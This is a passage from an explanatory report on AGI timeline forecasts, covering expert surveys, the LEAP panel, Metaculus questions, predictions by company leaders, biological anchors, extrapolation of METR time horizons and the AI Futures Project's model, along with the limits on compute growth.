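### Which results hold up

Surveys from different years can be soundly compared when the questions, the mix of wordings and the kind of respondent stay the same. If a wording makes every forecast too late, it does so in both years, so it should not create a false change between them. The 2023 and 2024 surveys meet this condition fairly well, apart from the lower response rate. The 2022 survey used fewer venues, but in 2023 the HLMI dates from the old and new venues differed by only about three months.

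HLMI and FAOL agree well about how expectations changed after 2022, once one looks at the wait in proportion to its length.

| Change in the expected wait | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 38 to 24 years (−37%) | 142 to 93 years (−35%) |
| 2023 to 2024 | 24 to 18 years (−25%) | 93 to 74 years (−20%) |

It is therefore safer to say that researchers cut their expected wait by about a third in the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 than that they moved their date by 13 years, because the 13-year shift holds only for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date moved 28 years later, so those surveys show no clear trend.

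Comparisons between different series of surveys are much less reliable. The 2019 survey changed the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data can't be compared directly with the surveys of 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* has the one result based on asking the same people twice, a move from 2062 to 2076. The new definition weakens that result too, because the respondents may have been reacting partly to it.

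No single year from these surveys is very reliable, whether 2042, 2098 or the combined 2073. The 80% date for FAOL, 2843, is the least reliable because it lies centuries beyond most of the answers and depends on respondents who gave very distant dates or almost no chance. A fair quotation would give the exact milestone and at least two probabilities with their years, for example that respondents in 2023 saw a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110.

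The early part of the forecasts depends less on the wording. In 2023 the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. Even when asked about FAOL, respondents gave a 20% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2051, and they had not yet seen a reasoning model.

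## What do forecasting panels, prediction platforms and company leaders say?

Leaders of AI companies mostly expect AGI by about 2030. Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expect it around the end of 2030, and the experts on a large regular panel expect it around 2050 or later. These groups differ partly because they define AGI differently, but even forecasters who use nearly the same definition disagree by a decade or more.

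### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. Every month, LEAP surveys computer scientists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. In its first surveys, in 2025, the panel included 119 people who work on AI policy and 68 economists, most of them professors. The institute also asks the same questions of about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, so they probably think about them for longer than researchers who answer a single survey.

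The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

1. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
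2. Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this a hard test. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but only matched the average tax inspector would not pass. The test is still easier than HLMI, the AI Impacts milestone, because it excludes physical work and an AI could pass while failing at a tenth of the tasks and costing more than people.

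The institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median answer was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. The institute then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The experts gave 2050 only for the case where AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by 80% removes the assumption.

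| By the end of | Experts' forecast if the panel agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the median answers to two questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other.

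The date is also when panellists would agree, which might be a year or more after a new system appeared, because they would need time to see how it performed in dozens of professions.

The institute has published highlights from two later surveys on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither gives a new AGI date, so the 2050 forecast predates GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic. The panel's views may have changed since, but they have not changed quickly in the past. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would matter by 2040, using a ten-level scale with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39.

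### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and forecast. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates and can change it at any time. Metaculus keeps everyone's latest curve, numbers the curves from the oldest (1) to the newest, and gives curve number n a weight proportional to e^√n. The published forecast is the weighted average of the curves.

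These weights strongly favour recent forecasts. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so have half the total weight, and the newest 190 have about nine-tenths. The forecast can therefore respond to news within days, even though most users never return to update their curves. But the resulting date mostly reflects the opinions of a few dozen people, who may have come back because something had just impressed them.

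### What the two Metaculus questions require

Metaculus has two main questions about AGI, both from 2020. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Each requires a single system to meet all of its criteria.

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions |
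| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, and reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US school exam | Score at least 75% in every subject of MMLU and 90% on average |
| Programming | – | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level problems at the first attempt |
| Other | Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given a suitable robot body |

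In a Turing test, judges talk to a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a person.

A system could meet the easier criteria without being general in any useful sense, because they don't require it to finish a week's work, learn a new job or notice its own mistakes. Even the harder criteria may be too weak. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money betting market on Manifold, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not want to call the first qualifying system AGI. The creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could still qualify.

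The criteria can also exclude a system that most people would call AGI. One that did all desk work better than people but could not control a robot would fail the model-car test. It might fail the Turing test too, because a judge would notice if it answered instantly or knew too much, and companies generally train their models to say they are AI. For a system to pass, somebody would have to build it to imitate a person for two hours and then organise the test.

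These obstacles matter most for the easier question, because current models are probably close to meeting its academic criteria. One user of Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the video game and the single-system requirement. The date therefore depends partly on whether anybody runs all the tests on one model.

### The Metaculus dates since 2020

*The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025), a report by MIT Technology Review Insights sponsored by the chip designer Arm, reports that aggregate forecasts of AGI went from 50 years away when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 to five years away at the end of 2024. The five-year figure fits the harder Metaculus question well. For the easier question, most of the fall came in 2022 and 2023, when the median forecast moved from the early 2040s to the mid-2020s. At one point the median was 18 October 2025.

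| Reading | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between July 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the easier question moved more than a year later, while models improved rapidly. The date could have moved this far without forecasters becoming more pessimistic. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance of a qualifying system by 28 December 2025, 50% by May 2027 and 75% by May 2030. When December passed without one, the 25% chance assigned to that period was ruled out, and the median moved to the date at which the original forecast reached 62.5%. That date is around November 2028 if the probability between May 2027 and May 2030 is spread evenly. In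 June 2026 the median on Metaculus was 23 June 2028, slightly earlier than this calculation suggests.

Both dates then moved earlier within three months, by almost a year for the easier question and about two years for the harder one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time. METR published its findings on Anthropic after the October reading, so those findings can't have caused the change.

In October, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance of a system qualifying on the easier question by 23 September 2026, a month earlier. They apparently thought that a system might already have met the criteria without anyone having confirmed it. On another question, the median forecast for the time between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the first general AI.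 Medians of different questions don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the one about superintelligence, but the forecasts are still inconsistent with each other.

### Company leaders

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted some of the earliest dates. He prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning AI that has a Nobel laureate's knowledge in many fields, can use text, audio and physical tools, and can work towards goals on its own. In 2025 he predicted it would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reported that, when reminded of this at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said the exact time was hard to know but he didn't think it would be "that far off". He also said that within 6 to 12 months, a period that ends in January 2027, a model might do everything software engineers do.

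Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, appeared with Amodei and put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. According to NDTV's *A Tale Of Two Strategies*, Hassabis thought AI still had difficulty with scientific creativity, reasoning and real-world experiments, while Amodei suggested AGI could arrive in one to two years. The two statements are compatible, although the press presented them as a sharp disagreement. Someone who sees a 50% chance by 2030 could easily see a 25% chance by 2028, and Amodei said "could" without giving a probability.

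Sam Altman of OpenAI has been less precise. In 2025 he described systems with AGI-like properties as "coming into view", and in September 2026 OpenAI announced the "AGI era" without giving a test that others could apply. The company's March 2028 target for automated research is easier to check. Jack Clark of Anthropic has also forecast a research milestone, though an AI that reached it would not necessarily be AGI. In May 2026 he gave roughly a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028.

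Some safety researchers became much more alarmed in November. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Ajeya Cotra wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. But even the people most worried about AI risks usually think the worst of them are a few years away.

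### The doubters

TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AGI is about a decade away because current agents are not close to general ability. He made the estimate in October 2025, so it points to about 2035. That is fifteen years earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050, although people often cite Karpathy as a sceptic.

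In September 2026, Yann LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, which leaves open when another method might succeed. The same month, Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. He is right that it falls short of the stricter definitions, since no public model has met LEAP's test, but that is little evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2030.

### The forecasts side by side

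Where a forecaster gave no probability, the table says so.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Condition or probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields | No probability | 2027 or 2028 |
| Metaculus, easier question, October 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including a video game | Median, no condition | September 2027 |
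| Clark, May 2026 | AI that builds its successor without people | About 60% | End of 2028 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | AGI, including scientific creativity | 50% | 2030 |
| Metaculus, harder question, October 2026 | One system that passes four tests, including robotic assembly | Median, no condition | November 2030 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI, without an exact test | No probability | About 2035 |
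| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50%, if science continues without major disruption | 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median, if the panel agrees before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | The same | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 50%, no condition | 2098 |

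### How much do definitions explain?

Definitions explain much, but not all, of the 70-year range in the table. Almost any machine that qualified as HLMI would also be AGI by LEAP's definition, so the LEAP date should be earlier. It is eight years later, even though the LEAP survey took place after more than a year of further progress. The need for the panel to agree might account for a year or two of that gap. The rest probably comes from differences in who responded and how the question was put.

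*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (FutureSearch, April 2026) tried to compare forecasts that used the same definition. It collected 15 forecasts of when AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The medians still ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. FutureSearch, which sells AI tools for research and forecasting, says some of the forecasters used only roughly this definition. The range might be narrower if they all answered exactly the same question, but it might be wider if it included people such as LeCun, who don't publish dates.

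LEAP provides a cleaner test because everyone gets the same wording. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LEAP's first surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. These figures cover all of LEAP's questions, not just AGI, but they show that experts disagree a great deal even when they know exactly what they are forecasting.

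LEAP experts and Metaculus users disagree partly about how likely AGI is to take a very long time. The median LEAP expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree this century that AGI had arrived. In 2025, Metaculus users gave only about a 1.4% chance that the harder criteria would still be unmet at the end of 2199.

FutureSearch also tracked how people changed their forecasts. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved theirs later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. FutureSearch pointed out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next change. If they expect to move their date earlier next month, they already have a reason to move it now.

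### Who gains from an early or a late date?

Company leaders have a financial reason to give early dates, because investors are more willing to pay for data centres if they think AGI is close. *The Economist*, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing". Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings. Leaders can also have policy reasons for giving early dates. Amodei has called for strict controls on exports of advanced chips, which he defends on safety grounds but which would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

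But company leaders also see unreleased models at work, which most outsiders can't. A leader's forecast of early AGI could reflect that evidence, salesmanship or both, and outsiders can't tell which while the companies keep the evidence secret.

Doubters have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start a company developing a different kind of AI, so he benefits if investors lose faith in language models. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on arguing that deep learning has limits. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

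People who campaign for AI safety get more attention and probably more donations when danger seems near. They also know each other well. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member who has issued similar warnings, and Kokotajlo works with Eli Lifland; both are among the 15 forecasters in FutureSearch's chart. Agreement among this group's forecasts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which is part of this community, concluded that every group of experts has its own weaknesses and that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable.

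Incentives can't explain everything these people say. In 2025, Amodei and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later, though earlier dates would have better suited an investor pitch or a campaign. Superforecasters and Metaculus users have less to gain from promoting a particular date, but being wrong on this question would also do them little harm. They earn their reputations on forecasts that can be scored within months or a few years, and no one can fully score a forecast for 2047 before then.

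## How do forecasters calculate a date from trends and models?

To calculate a date, forecasters have to estimate how far AI still has to go and how fast it is progressing. They have fairly good data on the speed but know much less about the distance, because nobody knows what test score or how much compute would be enough for AI to take over a whole kind of work. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra measured the distance in training compute. People who extrapolate METR's chart measure it in hours of human work, and the AI Futures Project now prefers to measure it by how much AI speeds up programmers. In November 2026, the project's forecasters concluded that AI able to replace AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, but they relied heavily on a single estimate from one company.

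### Biological anchors

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy when she wrote her report. She wanted a date for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since brains are the only working examples of general intelligence, she used them to estimate how much compute a developer would need. Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate the compute needed to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.
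2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce that requirement.
3. Estimate how much compute the richest developer could afford each year, given the price of computing and the developer's willingness to spend.
4. For each year, calculate the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the requirement.

The first step is the hardest. Cotra made six comparisons, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight.

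| Anchor | What it compares the training run with | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does between birth and adulthood | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
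| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation nervous systems did while human intelligence evolved | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Cotra's central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so the lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ operations, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations.

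Each anchor gives a range of possible compute requirements, and developers can afford more of that range over time. Suppose that by some year they can afford 95% of the lifetime anchor's range, 60% of the range for the three brain-sized networks, half of the genome anchor's range and none of evolution's. The chance of transformative AI by then is 0.05 × 95% + 0.65 × 60% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 49%, so the median date would be slightly later.

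Cotra's median in 2020 was around 2050. In August 2022 she moved it to around 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had lowered her threshold for AI capability, because AI that could automate AI research would probably bring the other changes soon afterwards. She also thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough.

The best-known critic of the method is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argued in 2021 that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that we can infer almost nothing about how much one needs from how much the other needs. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used a similar comparison to predict that computers would match the brain by about 2010. GPT-4 gives this objection some support. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twenty times the raw lifetime figure,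 and it did not transform the world. But Cotra had given that anchor a weight of only 5%, and had assumed that a real training run would probably need much more than the raw figure. The more serious problem is that the anchors cover such a wide range that her personal weights largely determine the date.

She also seems to have underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. If algorithms and the price of computing each improve twofold every two and a half years, and spending doubles every two, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. Each extra factor of ten in the requirement then adds about 2.6 years to the forecast. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year instead, as some recent estimates suggest, a factor of ten adds only 1.3 years. A developer who needed a million times more effective compute would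 have it in 8 years instead of 15. (Spending can't double forever. Once it levels off, a factor of ten takes more than four years at the slower rate of algorithmic progress.)

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Anyone can extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

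A popular target is one working month, or 167 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon would need a horizon 10.4 times as long, which is about 3.4 doublings. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 207 days since 2019.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.4 | 10 months | 23 months |
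| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.0 | 20 months | 47 months |
| 10,000 hours (five working years) | 9.3 | 27 months | 63 months |

METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so the first row gives a date between early 2027 and early 2028. Progress since then has been closer to the fast rate. In May, The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reported that Cotra thought a horizon of 100 hours was plausible by the end of the year. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February would require a doubling every three and a half months, which is about the rate in the newest reported figures.

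The forecast date is later if AI must do the work more reliably. On the example curve used earlier to explain METR's method, the 80% horizon is about 1.7 doublings behind the 50% horizon, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add five months at the fast rate and about a year at the slow one.

The doubling time could also keep shrinking. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, gave considerable weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This is plausible because a programmer who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may be easier. On such a curve, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first takes 89 days, the horizon becomes infinite after about 29 months.

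The blogger titotal objected to this curve in *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025). For a given doubling time, the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whether it is 16 hours or 16 seconds today, so METR's measurements of current ability barely affect the predicted date. A fair reply is that the argument about skills applies only to long tasks, and that nobody should start the curve at 16 seconds. But the evidence for the curve then has to come from the newest models, and METR's results of November 2026 fit a steady doubling time well.

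The weakest assumption in any horizon forecast is that a model with a month-long horizon could do a month of somebody's job. METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work, which includes changes of plan, disagreements with colleagues and facts that nobody wrote down. A model with a 50% horizon of one month also fails half of month-long projects, so somebody has to check its work to find the failures. METR's original study had little bearing on AGI, apart from some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many readers had taken the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years.

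Naam calls this a selection bias, because test designers need tasks they can mark mechanically. His figures, described earlier, allow a rough correction. The 80% horizon inferred for OpenAI's agents was about 33 times as long as the one he found in their real research work. That is five doublings, so real work would be 15 months behind the tests at the fast rate and almost three years behind at the slow one. This correction assumes that the gap stays the same, but Naam thinks it is growing.

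### The AI Futures Project's model

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of an AI company that automates its coding and then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. They based the dates on a separate statistical forecast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model, which works roughly like this:

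1. Each forecaster estimates the effective compute needed for the automated coder, AI that could replace all of an AI company's programmers.
2. The model projects growth in the company's compute and research staff.
3. As AI improves, it does more of the coding. It also gets better "research taste", which is skill at choosing which experiments to run. Both make algorithms improve faster, which brings the next improvement forward.
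4. The simulation continues through the automated coder to later milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher, AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best ones without AI.

The forecasters give a range for each input. The computer runs the simulation many times with different values from those ranges, and the spread of the resulting dates is the forecast.

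For the first step, they originally asked what time horizon an automated coder would need. Kokotajlo (2026) explained in April that he had changed two of his estimates. He now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an automated coder needed an 80% horizon of one year instead of three. The first change came from METR's newer data. The second was more of a judgement, because he was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. A simple calculation gives an idea of their effects. If today's 80% horizon were two hours, these would be the waiting times with no change in the doubling time:

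| 80% horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 64 months | 46 months |
| One working year | 55 months | 40 months |

The two changes together bring the date forward by two years. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by about a year and a half.

By August, the forecasters had become dissatisfied with this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it had "huge weaknesses". It is unclear how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the doubling time will shrink.

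They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Changing one number at a time shows how much each matters.

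| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | May 2029 |

Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than one doubling, so the date depends more on the current uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, while METR's second trial, which probably understated the benefit, found between 1.04 and 1.2.

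The doubling time depends on the same staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues argue that the trend would still be roughly right if people exaggerated by the same amount each time. But the method subtracts 1 from the uplift, so a small error in the first survey has a large effect. The amount above 1 grew 6-fold if the true starting point was 1.5, and 30-fold if it was 1.1.

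They also extrapolated AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo got similar dates for the automated coder from all three methods, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more encouraging if different people had chosen the inputs to each method without knowing the other results.

### How the forecasts moved between April 2025 and August 2026

The *AI 2027* scenario uses the year its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their medians because the forecast had a long tail of later dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published with the scenario, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change. The other authors had later medians. FutureSearch (2025), which helped make the forecast behind the scenario,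 recalled six months later that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the project's own forecasters did.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
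| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did. AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to its forecasters' lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. Newspapers reported a larger change. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously. That comparison exaggerates the change because it compares the most likely year in one forecast with the median in another.

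In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier again, after METR's new trend and several strong models. The August changes were smaller. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave a median of January 2029. The three disagreed far more about late dates than about early ones. Their 10% points all fell between January and June 2027, but their 90% points were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2050 for Halstead and 2070 for Lifland.

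### Why Kokotajlo returned to 2027

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project released a new forecast. All its authors now expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest reason. They calculated from it that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The model was wrong about the same input that had pushed its dates back a year earlier.

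They then calculated new dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
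| Keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date partly because it includes further acceleration from automation. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because progress must then grow more slowly than in most of the runs that reach a speed-up of 1.7.

This is serious evidence for earlier dates, but the agreement between the rows adds less support than it seems to, because most of them use data from Anthropic. If the company's inside view of its own progress is wrong, several rows would be affected at once. OpenAI's study, which found a much smaller change, came out after the forecast.

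Filtering the simulations also treats METR's estimate as certain. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more, then reads a report that finds one. If such a report is 80% likely when the speed-up is real and 20% likely when it isn't, the chance rises to 14%. If the 20% is instead 2%, it rises to about 63%. The right probability therefore depends on how reliable METR's figure is, and METR itself considered it very uncertain. The project's forecasters did not rely on the filter alone, however, and they already knew that the model behind the 4% was rough. They looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

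Other people who follow the subject closely changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that people were starting to expect superintelligence in 2027 by default. He also asked why people had needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

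Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is more doubtful than Kokotajlo. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Their probabilities are closer together than the dates they forecast, and both men thought that even a 20% chance would justify serious preparation.

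A superhuman AI researcher would also not necessarily be AGI. The project's forecasters gave probabilities between 35% and 65% that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028, so at least one of them thinks it will probably take longer. To get from a superhuman AI researcher to AGI, they have to assume that AI that excels at AI research will quickly produce AI that excels at everything else. METR's evidence on benchmark progress doesn't test that assumption.

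The project had already accepted some earlier criticism. In August it added the time needed for training runs to its model, which made very fast acceleration less likely. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also acknowledged that a widely shared graph of their original forecast contained an error. The 80% time horizon had grown about as fast as in a correct central run of the old model, but only two-thirds as fast as the graph showed.

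### Limits on compute, power and money

The strongest case for later dates is that the compute behind recent progress can't keep growing as fast. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, a company would have to multiply its spending 2.4-fold annually to keep up. Annual spending of $50 billion would become about $3.6 trillion after five years, more than a tenth of the present US economy. If chips also became 40% more energy-efficient each year, a company that now uses one gigawatt of power would need 73 gigawatts after five years, about 15% of US electricity use. Revenue from better AI could pay for part of this, but construction would still take years.

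A slowdown in compute growth would matter more if algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Researchers need compute to run experiments, so they might develop fewer new ideas if they had fewer new chips. METR researchers examined this possibility in a paper on slower growth in training compute, which METR cites as one reason capabilities might decelerate.

Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon that doubles every 89 days, and compute and algorithms each contribute half of that growth. Suppose also that growth in compute halves after a year.

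| What slows down | Time to a horizon of one working year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 months |
| Compute only | 23 months |
| Compute and algorithms | 29 months |

A slowdown delays more distant targets by longer, because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. A forecast of 2028 might move by a few months, while a forecast of 2040 could move by many years.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the improvement from 100 times more compute at run time. Developers could afford this at first because they used so little compute for reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% of a training budget, a tenfold increase raises the whole budget by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises it by 83%, and the one after that makes it 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore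 expects some of the recent speed-up to be temporary. More compute at run time is not an easy substitute, because the developer pays for it every time somebody uses the model.

Ord's argument about the cost of repeating the same method is convincing, but developers may find more efficient methods. Progress in 2025 shows that capabilities can rise without ever-larger training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in February 2026, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. METR also found no sign at Anthropic of a compute shortage in the coming year.

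The AI Futures Project's model already includes slower growth in compute and staff. When Lifland and Kokotajlo used it to adjust a simple projection, full coding automation moved from late 2027 to mid-2028, and superintelligence moved from mid-2029 to mid-2030. The delay is about a year or less because, in the model, AI takes over much of the research before the slowdown has much effect. If AI has not taken over that work by about 2030, progress would have to continue with slower growth in chips and money, and the remaining steps could take decades.

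## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and what makes them hard?

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives, but many forecasts of nearer events can now be checked. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI's test scores and AI companies' revenue would rise. They correctly expected little effect on the wider economy so far. Company leaders have more often predicted dates that were too early, as some of the founders of AI research did.

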